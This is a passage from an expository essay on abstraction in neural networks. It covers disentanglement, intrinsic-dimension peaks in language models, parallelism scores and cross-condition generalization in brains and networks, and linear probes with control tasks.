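These mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second program could choose u and v at random, convert them to size and brightness, and draw the circle. The two programs would produce the same pictures equally often, so you could not tell from any number of pictures which program had made them. The pictures alone would not make an autoencoder with two units more likely to learn size and brightness than u and v. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same.

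Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using the leading methods of the time. How well a model separated the factors depended more on the random starting point and the training settings than on the choice of method. They found no reliable way to identify the successful models without labels.

### What can rescue the bottleneck

Defenders of bottlenecks can fairly reply that these examples leave out much of what real training involves. Many features of the world are sparse. If size and brightness each differed from a default value in only a few pictures, u and v would both be active whenever either feature differed from its default. A training objective that rewards having few active units would then favour size and brightness over the mixtures.

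Labels help even more directly. If the single linear unit is trained to classify the shape instead of reconstructing the input, it will learn to ignore brightness, however much brightness varies.

The structure of the data can also take the place of labels. If two pictures show the same circle under different lighting, its size stays the same while u and v both change, so Wentworth and Lorell would call size a natural latent. Training a network to predict one picture from the other encourages it to isolate size.

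These replies probably explain why many autoencoders learn useful features. But sparsity, labels and paired pictures would favour the same features in a wide layer. Narrowness limits how much information passes through the layer, at least when there is noise, but the loss and the data determine which information passes.

### Measuring the dimension of a wide layer

Representations can also occupy few dimensions in a layer with many units. If a thousand activations all depend on a single changing quantity, the representations lie along a curve, and their intrinsic dimension is 1. The curve may bend through all thousand dimensions, so neither counting the units nor fitting a flat surface will reveal the low intrinsic dimension.

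The most common way to estimate intrinsic dimension, called TwoNN, uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the number within a given distance grows as the d-th power of that distance. The chance that the nearest neighbour is less than half as far away as the second is therefore 1/2ᵈ. This is a half in one dimension but less than one in a thousand in ten. On a line the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, while in ten dimensions it is typically only 7 percent further. For N points, the estimate is

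d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

where the sum runs over all the points. The method needs the points to be evenly spread only as far as the second neighbour, so the surface as a whole can be curved.

The estimated dimension depends on scale. A sheet of paper looks two-dimensional from across a room, but under a microscope its fibres extend in three dimensions. Similarly, noise in data usually makes the estimate too high at short distances. Doimo describes a variant called Gride, which compares the distances to more remote neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th. Researchers then look for a range of distances over which the estimate hardly changes.

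### A rise and fall in image networks

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of layers in 14 convolutional networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In nearly all of them, the dimension rose in the early layers and then fell steadily. In the two main families of networks, it reached 100 to 120 between a fifth and two-fifths of the way through the network. By the last hidden layer it was about 12 to 25, although these layers had between 512 and 4,096 units. Networks with a lower final dimension tended to make fewer mistakes on new photographs (the correlation between final dimension and error was 0.94).

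Two comparisons suggest that the fall in dimension reflects learning something general. In an untrained network, the dimension stayed almost flat from layer to layer. Ansuini and colleagues also trained a small network on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. It learned every training label, but the dimension increased considerably in the second half of the network.

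The drop in dimension to 12 is better evidence for compression than any evidence from bottlenecks, because no narrow layer forced it. In VGG-16, one of the 14 networks, the dimension was still rising after the number of units per layer had begun to drop substantially, so a layer's width and the dimension of its contents can move in opposite directions.

Ansuini and colleagues suggest that the dimension rises at first because early layers remove large, irrelevant differences such as brightness, which lets smaller differences show up in the estimate. They added a random amount of brightness to each digit picture, the same for every pixel in a picture. The estimated dimension of the input dropped from about 13 to about 3, because brightness now accounted for most of the distance between pictures. A linear autoencoder would therefore have kept the brightness. A network trained to classify these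 pictures still got about 98 percent right, and its dimension first rose and then fell, whereas with the original pictures it had not risen.

### The high-dimensional phase in language models

In classifiers, the layers near the output have both low dimension and useful content. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the reverse in language models. The researchers studied five models of similar size (OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B), each with 32 layers that represent a token with 4,096 numbers. They fed the models 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixed collection of text. At each layer, they used Gride to estimate the dimension of the last token's representations, because only the last token's representation can depend on the whole passage.

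The estimated dimensions were in the tens, far below the layer width of 4,096. In four of the five models, the dimension began rising around layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen by layer 20. OPT's peak came later, between about layers 17 and 23. All five models also had a second, usually smaller peak near the output. Since every layer has the same width, the architecture cannot explain these changes.

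The main peak depends on both training and meaningful text. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of their texts, the dimension stayed low throughout, and the peak was absent or greatly reduced. Untrained models had no peak. In copies of Pythia saved during training, the peak grew larger and sharper over time.

To find out what the layers contained, the researchers trained probes on several tasks. Two concerned the surface of a sentence, namely how long it was and which of 1,000 words it contained. Accuracy on these fell before or during the peak, although information about particular words partly returned later, probably because the model has to choose a word to output. Three other tasks required some grasp of grammar or meaning:

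- Detecting whether two neighbouring words had changed places.
- Detecting whether two clauses had changed places, as in a sentence that begins with "Then I decided" and ends with what happened "at first".
- Detecting whether a random word had replaced a noun or verb, as in "a sense of chalk and tranquility".

Accuracy on these three reached or approached its maximum during the peak. Linear classifiers for two practical tasks, recognizing toxic comments and telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, also came close to their maximum accuracy during the peak. The probes failed when the researchers shuffled the labels, so they were not merely memorizing their training examples, though how far probes can be trusted is a separate question.

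Abstract linguistic content thus becomes available in the peak layers, where the dimension is highest, and stays available as the dimension falls, so keeping it does not seem to require high dimension. Passages that were close together in one model's peak layers also tended to be close together in another model's. These passages were often far apart in the input layer, which suggests that the models had regrouped them by something other than their surface form.

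Cheng and colleagues report that models with an earlier peak predicted the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's onset and the prediction error. A higher peak was also associated with better prediction, but more weakly. These correlations come from 15 combinations of five models and three text collections, so they are suggestive at best.

### Whether meaning appears at the peak or after it

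Doimo and Alessandro Laio had also worked on an earlier study, *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023), which placed the most meaningful layers in the valley after the peak in dimension. The study examined transformers trained without labels on proteins and on images. In the largest protein model, the dimension rose to about 32 in the first third of the network and then settled between 5 and 7. In the valley, about 80 percent of a protein's nearest neighbours were its distant evolutionary relatives, which have a similar structure but very different sequences, compared with about 40 percent in the last hidden layer.

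Image GPT also grouped images by category most strongly where the dimension had dropped to a minimum, about two-fifths of the way through the network. A preliminary test of the language model Llama 2 70B gave a similar result for positive and negative sentences. Valeriani and colleagues concluded that large transformers behave like "sophisticated autoencoders", which first encode the data into a low-dimensional, abstract form and then decode it. The comparison holds without a narrow layer, though the dimension has to expand before it contracts.

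Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method may partly explain the disagreement. The earlier study averaged the representations of all the tokens and looked at nearest neighbours, whereas they used the last token and trained classifiers. The choice between neighbours and classifiers could matter a great deal. Suppose a layer represents shape as ±1 in one direction and has 20 other directions, each with a variance of 9. The other directions contribute about 360 to the squared distance between two random points, and a difference in shape adds only 4. Nearest neighbours would therefore carry almost no information about shape, but a linear classifier could recover it perfectly. If the network later shrinks the other directions, the dimension falls and nearest neighbours begin to match in shape.

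Both groups could be right if meaning becomes readable at the peak and comes to dominate the distances in the valley. The protein results fit this explanation fairly well, since the share of related neighbours was already growing during the peak and levelled off afterwards. But neither group tested it by applying both methods to the same layers.

### Later results and what the estimates measure

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, again found the peak in six models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using TwoNN and longer passages. Their probing results were noisier but broadly agreed with the earlier ones. They also compared sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" with versions that nested the clauses by replacing "and" with "that". When the sentences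 had four clauses, the nested versions had a higher dimension from around the peak onwards. In four of the six models, removing a layer within the peak was especially likely to change the predicted next token. This shows that the peak layers matter to the output, but it doesn't show that their high dimension matters, because removing a layer removes everything it computes.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the dimension peaked at about 19 to 22 in six smaller models with widths from 768 to 2,048, so more than doubling the width barely affected the peak. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) found that the layers at the peak also best predicted people's brain activity. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that in two further models, the layers just after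 the peak best predicted activity in visual areas.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result in the opposite direction, using prompts that expressed the same rules in two vocabularies with no words in common. In the middle layers, the representations for the two vocabularies became more alike and the rule became easier to read, while the estimated dimension fell. One possible reason is that prompts built around shared rules vary in fewer ways than passages from books and websites. These conflicting results mean that neither a high nor a low dimension can serve as a general test for abstraction.

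A more basic objection is that the measured rise in dimension can't be a rise in the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, proved that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, which is the case in almost all common designs. Such a layer can bend a line or flatten a sheet, but it can't turn a line into a sheet. For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because there are finitely many prompts of limited length and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

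The estimates nevertheless track a real property, which is how evenly the points spread in different directions. Points scattered on a strip of paper a metre long and a tenth of a millimetre wide look as if they lie on a line, unless there are enough of them to reveal the width. If a layer makes the strip 10,000 times wider, the same points look two-dimensional, although the strip had two dimensions all along. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) notes the reverse effect, that stretching one coordinate enough makes any surface appear one-dimensional. Schulte and Rügamer found that in several language and image models the estimated dimension rose and fell with a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over different directions.

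A linear bottleneck keeps the few directions with the most variance. If these claims are right, the early-to-middle layers of a language model do roughly the opposite, spreading the variance over more directions, and grammar and meaning become readable at about the same point.

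## Concept directions that stay the same across contexts

A classifier trained on all 32 pictures of squares and circles can read the shape from a hidden layer even if the layer just has one unit per picture. Neuroscientists Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) use a stricter test in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They say a group of neurons represents a variable in an "abstract format" if a classifier trained to read the variable in some conditions also works in others. For example, you could train a classifier to tell red squares from red circles, then test it on blue squares and circles.

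Bernardi and colleagues define cross-condition generalization performance as a linear classifier's accuracy in conditions it was not trained on. They average this accuracy over all the ways of choosing the training conditions. Ordinary tests of a classifier also use new examples, but from the same conditions as the training examples.

They also use a purely geometric measure, the parallelism score. Subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives a direction for "shape" among red things, and doing the same with the blue pictures gives a second shape direction. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With more than two contexts, the score is the average cosine over all pairs of directions. Yang and colleagues call the same quantity the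 abstraction score.

### Two layouts of the same four classes

Leaving position aside, there are four classes of picture. Here are two ways for a layer to represent them, one with two units and one with four:

| Class | Flat layout | Four-axis layout |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Blue square | (1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

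In the flat layout, the classes lie at the corners of a square. The shape direction is (2, 0) for both red and blue, so the score is 1. In the four-axis layout, the shape direction is (1, −1, 0, 0) for red and (0, 0, 1, −1) for blue. These directions are at right angles, so the score is 0.

A classifier trained on all four classes separates squares from circles perfectly with either layout. In the four-axis layout, the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1 give a sum of 1 for every square and −1 for every circle. But training only on red pictures provides no reason to put weight on the last two units. Every blue picture then gets a sum of 0, so the classifier does no better than chance on blue pictures. Both layouts hold the same 2 bits, so mutual information is the same for both.

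An advantage of the four-axis layout is that a linear classifier can separate red squares and blue circles from the other two classes, which is impossible in the flat layout. Bernardi and colleagues measure this kind of flexibility with shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of linear classifiers over every way of dividing the conditions into two equal groups.

There are layouts in between. Suppose we add a third unit to the flat layout, with an activation of h for red squares and blue circles and −h for the other two classes. The parallelism score becomes

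α = (1 − h²)/(1 + h²)

At h = 1 the score is 0, and the four points form a regular tetrahedron, as they do in the four-axis layout. At h = 0.5 the score is still 0.6, and the third unit separates the two diagonal pairs of classes well if there is little noise. So a layer can have fairly parallel directions without losing the other distinctions.

### From angles to errors

Yang and colleagues give an approximate formula for how often a shape classifier trained on red pictures will be wrong about blue ones:

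error ≈ Φ(−r α)

Here α is the score, and Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. The separation ratio r is half the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, divided by the spread of the blue pictures along the direction the classifier uses. For r = 2, the formula gives these errors:

| Parallelism score | Error on blue pictures |
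|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 84% |

If the spread is the same in every direction, a classifier trained on the blue pictures themselves would be wrong about 2 percent of the time regardless of the score, so testing it only on blue pictures would not reveal the problem.

The formula assumes that someone resets the threshold to the midpoint between the blue squares and the blue circles. Without this reset, a classifier can fail even when the directions are perfectly parallel. If we add 3 to the first activation of every blue picture in the flat layout, blue squares are at (4, −1) and blue circles at (2, −1). The shape direction is still (2, 0) and the score is still 1, but a classifier with its threshold at 0 labels every blue picture a square. Bernardi and colleagues warn about layouts like this, and about noise that tilts the classifier away from the line between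 the averages. A fraud monitor trained on emails could likewise flag every spreadsheet, even if fraud had the same direction in both. Cross-condition generalization is therefore the better test, and the parallelism score is mainly useful for explaining its results.

Language model researchers call much the same idea the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as consistent directions. In the classic example, from older models that represent each word by a single vector, "king" minus "queen" is roughly parallel to "man" minus "woman". In the formal version that Yang and colleagues adopt, changing only the concept in question always moves the representation in the same direction, though not necessarily by the same distance. They prove that, for a concept with two values, this is equivalent to a score of exactly 1. A score of −1 does not qualify, although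 the two directions lie along the same line, because changing female to male in one context would move the representation in the same direction as changing male to female in the other.

### Recordings from brains

Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys to look at one of four fractal images and then either release a button or keep holding it. The correct response to two of the images earned a liquid reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch. They had evidently grouped the rules into two sets, which Bernardi and colleagues call contexts.

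The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two regions of the prefrontal cortex. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four. Just before a new image appeared, linear classifiers could read most of the 35 divisions from every region. Very few passed the cross-condition test, so information can be easy to read in a real brain without being in a general format. The context and the reward on the previous trial passed in all three regions. The previous action passed only in the prefrontal regions, although classifiers could also read it from the hippocampus. After the image appeared, classifiers could still read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 percent accuracy, but cross-condition generalization there was no better than chance.

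It is less clear that the format affected what the monkeys did. When they made mistakes, cross-condition generalization for context dropped by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and by about 7 in each prefrontal region. Ordinary classification dropped by nearly as much, 5 to 7 points on average, but this drop was not statistically significant, so Bernardi and colleagues connect performance with the geometry in particular. However, the lack of significance was largely due to noisier estimates, so the monkeys may have had less information about the context on those trials.

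Other recordings suggest that learning can create concept directions that are shared across sets of stimuli. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a task in which one pair of colours indicated the context in one set of stimuli, and a different pair indicated it in another. Early in training, neurons that distinguished the contexts in one set tended not to distinguish them in the other (r = −0.15). After training, neurons that distinguished them in one set tended to do so in the other as well (r = 0.37), and a classifier trained to tell the contexts apart in one set also worked on the other.

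Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 neurons in 21 people who used a joystick to chase moving prey around a screen. Ten directions captured 71 percent of the variation related to the player's own position, but only 12 percent of the variation related to the position of the prey being chased. Linear decoders trained on one position still transferred to the other. Low noise might explain how they transferred between nearly separate codes, since it can compensate for a low score in the formula from Yang and colleagues. A score of 0.2 with a separation ratio of 10 gives the same 2 percent error as a score of 1 with a ratio of 2.

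### Learning many tasks

Artificial networks can develop the same format. Bernardi and colleagues trained one to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. There are again 35 ways to divide the eight digits into two groups of four. Linear classifiers could read all 35 from the last hidden layer with high accuracy, but only the two that the network had learned to report were in abstract format.

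Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, investigated how many tasks a network needs to learn to form abstract representations. Five continuous numbers described each stimulus, much as colour and shape might describe a berry. A separate network first scrambled these numbers across nearly 200 dimensions, so that a classifier trained on half the range of stimuli did much worse on the other half. They then trained a second network on the scrambled input. Each of its tasks was to say which side of a randomly placed flat boundary the original five numbers fell on.

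When the network was trained on a single task, its representations collapsed onto one line, which was enough for that task but of little use for new ones. With eight tasks, a classifier for a new task, trained on half the range of stimuli, was more than 90 percent accurate on the other half. With nine tasks, a linear formula fitted on one half could also predict the stimulus values in the other half fairly well (r² above 0.8), although the network had been trained only on yes-or-no tasks.

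The output layer can only take weighted sums of the last hidden layer, so training strengthens whatever part of that layer is linearly related to the answers. If many tasks all depend linearly on the same five numbers, their answers vary in roughly five independent directions, and a representation of those numbers serves every task.

The tasks have to share this structure. Johnston and Fusi also tried tasks that divided the range of stimuli into a grid and assigned each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. Networks trained only on these grid tasks did not develop a strongly abstract format for the five numbers. Networks trained on 15 of the original tasks still had one when they also learned more than 45 grid tasks. This makes sense because the original tasks all reinforce the same few directions, whereas the grid tasks have little in common.

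The results are also evidence against the idea that compression produces abstraction. The network trained on one task had the most compressed representation but generalized worst. Johnston and Fusi also obtained the abstract format in networks whose layers were all as wide as the input, so the format did not require a narrow layer.

### A theorem about the best possible network

Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, proved that under certain conditions the parallelism score has to be exactly 1. Their main theorem is about a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and they extend it to deeper networks and other activation functions. The conditions are:

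- The network has one yes-or-no output for each variable, such as one for shape and one for colour.
- Every combination of values is equally common in the training data.
- The inputs for different combinations are uncorrelated, or else they already reflect the required variables at least as strongly as any other grouping.
- The loss is the squared error plus a small penalty on the size of the weights.
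- The hidden layer has at least two units per variable, and the weights have reached a global minimum, the lowest loss possible.

For shape and colour, the best network has four kinds of hidden unit, which respond to squares, circles, red things and blue things. Apart from scale, a red square produces the activations (1, 0, 1, 0), a red circle (0, 1, 1, 0), a blue square (1, 0, 0, 1) and a blue circle (0, 1, 0, 1). The shape direction is therefore (1, −1, 0, 0) in both colours. The four-axis layout, in which each combination has its own axis, would also allow perfect answers, but the penalty on weights rules it out because sharing units between red and blue squares allows smaller weights overall.

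In this ideal network, all the training pictures from one class also have identical representations, so the representations contain no information about a square's position. The labels and the penalty together cause this, however wide the layer is.

The flat layout is already present in the labels. If we treat each class's pair of correct answers as a point, the four points form that layout, and the theorem in effect shows that the hidden layer reproduces it. Suppose the network instead had to report the colour and whether a picture belongs to the group "red square or blue circle". The theorem would still apply, and this grouping would score 1. Shape would score −1, because changing a circle into a square moves a red picture into the group and a blue picture out of it. The theorem therefore shows that a network can learn a general format for whatever it is trained to report, but it gives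 no reason to think that the network will arrive at the better concept, "square", without being trained on it.

### What happens during training

Real networks rarely reach a global minimum, and Yang and colleagues note that scores seldom reach 1. They worked out how the score changes during training in a simplified network with one linear hidden layer and an output layer that is always optimal for the current hidden layer. This network has two variables, shape and colour, as in the simplest case of the theorem.

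Their results depend on a ratio, ν. It compares how strongly a set of points separates red squares and blue circles from the other two classes with how strongly it separates squares from circles. In the layout with the extra unit, ν is h², so the score is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). The inputs have a ratio νx and the target outputs have a ratio νy. After enough training, the score of the hidden layer settles at

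α = (1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy))

In one of their simulations, νx = 0.39 and νy = 0.08. The inputs alone then score 0.44 and the targets alone score 0.85. The square root of 0.39 × 0.08 is 0.177, so the hidden layer ends up with a score of 0.70, between the two. If either ratio is zero, the hidden layer ends up with a score of 1, which agrees with the theorem of Wang and colleagues. One of the ratios is usually zero when the labels simply state the shape and the colour.

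With L hidden layers, assuming that training strengthens them all equally, the ratio in the last one becomes

ν = νx^(1/(L+1)) × νy^(L/(L+1))

For the same inputs and targets, the final score is 0.70 with one hidden layer, 0.80 with four and 0.83 with nine, and it approaches 0.85 as more layers are added. Within a single network, the score moves layer by layer from the inputs' score towards the last layer's. This is probably the closest thing there is to a mathematical version of the textbook claim that deeper layers are more abstract. However, depth brings the score closer to that of the targets, so if the targets are less abstract than the inputs, adding layers makes the last layer less abstract.

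The size of the random starting weights affects how the score changes during training, but not its final value. In typical conditions, if the starting weights are very small, the score rises to near 1 and only later falls to its final value. The smaller the starting weights, the longer the score stays near 1, so a network trained for a practical length of time may look permanently abstract. With very large starting weights, the score never rises noticeably above its final value.

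To test whether these results hold outside the simplified setting, Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on computer-generated pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, with random sizes, orientations, and floor and wall colours. The highest score during training fell as the starting weights got larger. The final score was higher in deeper networks and in later layers of the same network. The networks were small and the two concepts simple, but the networks had non-linear units and were trained in the usual way, which the exact solutions leave out.

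### Why non-linear units weaken the alignment

A layer's non-linear function can destroy parallel directions present in its weighted sums. Let s be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. Suppose four units compute s + c, s − c, c − s and −s − c. Before the ReLU, a red square gives (2, 0, 0, −2) and a red circle gives (0, −2, 2, 0). The shape direction is (2, 2, −2, −2) for both colours, so the score is 1. The ReLU leaves exactly one active unit for each class, which produces the four-axis layout and a score of 0.

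Yang and colleagues prove that a ReLU never raises a positive score in a very wide layer whose weighted sums follow a bell curve. The same holds for a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero, and for an S-shaped function much like tanh. Their formulas imply that a ReLU lowers the score from 1 to about 0.47 when the weighted sums reflect only shape and colour, in equal strength.

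This is consistent with the theorem of Wang and colleagues, in which ReLU units have a score of exactly 1, because the two results describe different kinds of units. In the theorem's ideal network, each unit depends on only one variable and its weighted sum is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The bell-curve assumption describes units that mix shape and colour.

If non-linear functions weaken the alignment, removing one just before measuring should strengthen it. Yang and colleagues tested this on large trained models by replacing the GELU function in a single layer with a function that leaves its input unchanged. They first used DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, with the same pictures of cubes and spheres. Replacing GELU raised the shape score or left it unchanged in each of the 24 layers. In the unmodified model, the score also increased with depth.

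The other model was Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google. The concepts were 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like "water" and "agua". The score compared the differences between the two words across all 80 pairs. Removing the non-linear function in the last layer raised the score for all 18 concepts, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. The researchers also trained a classifier on 40 of the word pairs to identify which of the two languages a word was in, and tested it on the other 40. Removing the function raised the classifier's average accuracy from 94.4 to 95.3 percent and lowered it for only one concept. The effect is consistent but small, and it gives researchers a slightly better way to find a direction. It does not mean that the model would work better without the function.

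The classifier was already 94 percent accurate when the score was only 0.2, probably because averaging removes the peculiarities of each word pair. For example, if each difference has length 1 and consists of a shared part and an unrelated individual part, and the cosine between any two differences is 0.2, then the average of 40 differences has a cosine of about 0.95 with the shared direction. A concept direction can therefore generalize well even when the score between individual examples is low.

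Yang and colleagues also looked for the effect of depth in existing recordings from two macaques. They compared V4, a middle stage of the visual system, with the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage. The macaques saw pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals, which differ in whether they are natural and whether they have legs or other limbs. The score was 0.68 higher in the inferotemporal cortex for both properties. Classifiers trained to detect limbs in one context were right 60 percent of the time in the other when they used recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, compared with 37 percent for V4. For naturalness, the figures were 66 and 39 percent.

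The difference between the regions is large, but 60 to 66 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The V4 results are below 50 percent, which suggests that the directions there partly reverse between contexts. Each combination also has only one category, so the classifiers may have detected a simpler difference than "naturalness". For example, fruits and animals may have rounder outlines than boats and tables.

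### How good a definition it is

This account of abstraction comes closer than the earlier ones to measuring generality directly. The layer with one unit per picture fails the test, as it should. A layer that responds to all pictures alike also fails, because no classifier can identify the shape from its responses. The test doesn't depend on how many bits a layer holds or how many dimensions its representations seem to have.

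However, the test conditions are usually new only to the classifier. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that their monkeys had seen all eight conditions many times, and they assume that transfer between familiar conditions is a good guide to performance in new ones. With an artificial network, researchers can test this assumption by leaving blue squares out of its training. A score calculated from pictures the network was trained on is weaker evidence, and it also doesn't show whether later layers use the direction.

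The experimenter also has to choose which variable to test. Bernardi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing all 35 equal divisions of their eight conditions. The 32 pictures of squares and circles have about 300 million such divisions, and photographs have no predefined list of conditions to divide. A network could represent a property in a general format, but if nobody thought to test for it, researchers would conclude that the network had no abstraction for that property.

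Another limitation is that the definition recognizes only linear formats. Suppose a layer represents position on a circular track by two activations, cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the angle around the track. One step clockwise moves the representation in opposite directions at the top and bottom of the circle. For eight evenly spaced positions, the average parallelism score for "one step clockwise" is −0.14. Yet a single rule, a rotation by 45 degrees, describes the step at every position, which seems fully general. Brains appear to use codes of this kind. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) contrasts the flat, abstract codes for position that its networks learned with the doughnut-shaped code that animals use to sense their own location, which it does not count as abstract. There is a good reason to look for linear formats first, since the next layer of a network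 begins with weighted sums and can use these formats most easily, but a few more layers can also compute a rotation.

Finally, a layer can pass the test without discarding any information. In the flat layout, shape and colour both score 1, and adding a separate unit for each of the eight positions would change neither score. This fits the disentangling that Bengio and colleagues recommended, but not Locke's view that abstraction leaves out particulars. The layer in which all squares coincide also passes for shape, so the test cannot distinguish a network that has discarded the particulars from one that stores them where they do not interfere with the concept direction.

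## What probes and single neurons show

To find where in a network a property becomes easy to read, researchers often train a separate probe on each layer. The network's own weights stay fixed, and the probe receives only one layer's activations, h, together with the correct labels. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used probes that compute

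softmax(Wh + b)

W is a table of weights with one row per category, b adds a constant to each category's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training the probe adjusts only W and b, so it doesn't change the network. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at different points.

No layer can add information about the input, so when probe accuracy rises with depth, the layers are putting existing information into a format that weighted sums can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information and its format by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the bytes in the image file. Both contain the same information, but only the photograph would let someone recognize the lion in time to escape.

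### A steady rise in image classifiers

Alain and Bengio put probes after each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The probe on the input was wrong 99 percent of the time. The error was 94 percent after the first block, 76 percent after the seventh, 51 percent after the thirteenth and 31 percent after the last. The error rose only once, by one percentage point. Nothing in training directly required probes on the middle layers to become steadily more accurate.

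Some of this improvement comes from the later probes receiving more numbers. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each filter's activations over the whole picture. The probe on the input therefore received only three numbers, the average amounts of red, green and blue, while the probe on the last block received 2,048. But six consecutive blocks in the middle all supplied 1,024 numbers, and the error still fell from 77 to 51 percent across them, so the number of inputs doesn't explain all of the improvement.

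The labels in this experiment were also the answers the network was trained to give, so the curve shows only that the layers get closer to the network's output, not that they become more abstract in general.

### Units that match words

A linear probe combines all the units in a layer, so it can't show whether any single unit stands for a concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested units one at a time, using photographs in which people had marked colours, textures, parts, objects and other concepts. For each unit, they highlighted the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. For each of 1,197 concepts, they then divided the overlap between the highlighted area and the concept's area by the total area the two covered. They called the unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the result for that concept was above 0.04.

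This threshold is lenient. If a unit highlights 100 pixels and lamps cover 100 pixels, an overlap of eight pixels gives a score of 8/192, or about 0.042, which is enough to count the unit as a lamp detector. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

In AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. This agrees with the textbook claim. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the labels written by people in the fifth layer. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent.

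Some labels leave it unclear how abstract a unit is. The method labeled one unit "crosswalk" that a person had labeled "horizontal lines", and it labeled another "chequered" that a person had labeled "windows". A crosswalk is much more abstract than a set of stripes, but many of the same photographs would activate a detector for either.

Bau and colleagues also rotated the fifth layer's representation at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the 256 old ones. The number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. A linear probe can undo a rotation, so the layer was just as useful for classification as before. Probe accuracy and the number of matching units therefore measure different things, and training had produced the match between units and concepts.

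Tripling the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 units gave many more concepts a matching unit, although the modified network was half a percentage point less accurate than the standard one. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. The kinds of concepts detected also depended on the training task. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and one that learned to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors.

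### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

A probe may succeed because the property is already easy to read from the raw input. Alain and Bengio's probe identified about 92 percent of MNIST digits from the pixels alone. When they passed the images through an untrained network with random weights, the probe's accuracy rose to 98 percent, mostly because of the first ReLU. That network had learned nothing about digits, so high probe accuracy alone doesn't show that a network has formed an abstraction. Researchers can control for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network, and counting only the improvement over both.

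A flexible probe can also learn the task itself, even if the layer doesn't represent the answer. If a layer's activations identify the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any labelling. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this using ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence. In the real task, the probe had to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random tag, so "dog" might always count as a past-tense verb. A probe can succeed at this only by memorizing each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

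| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

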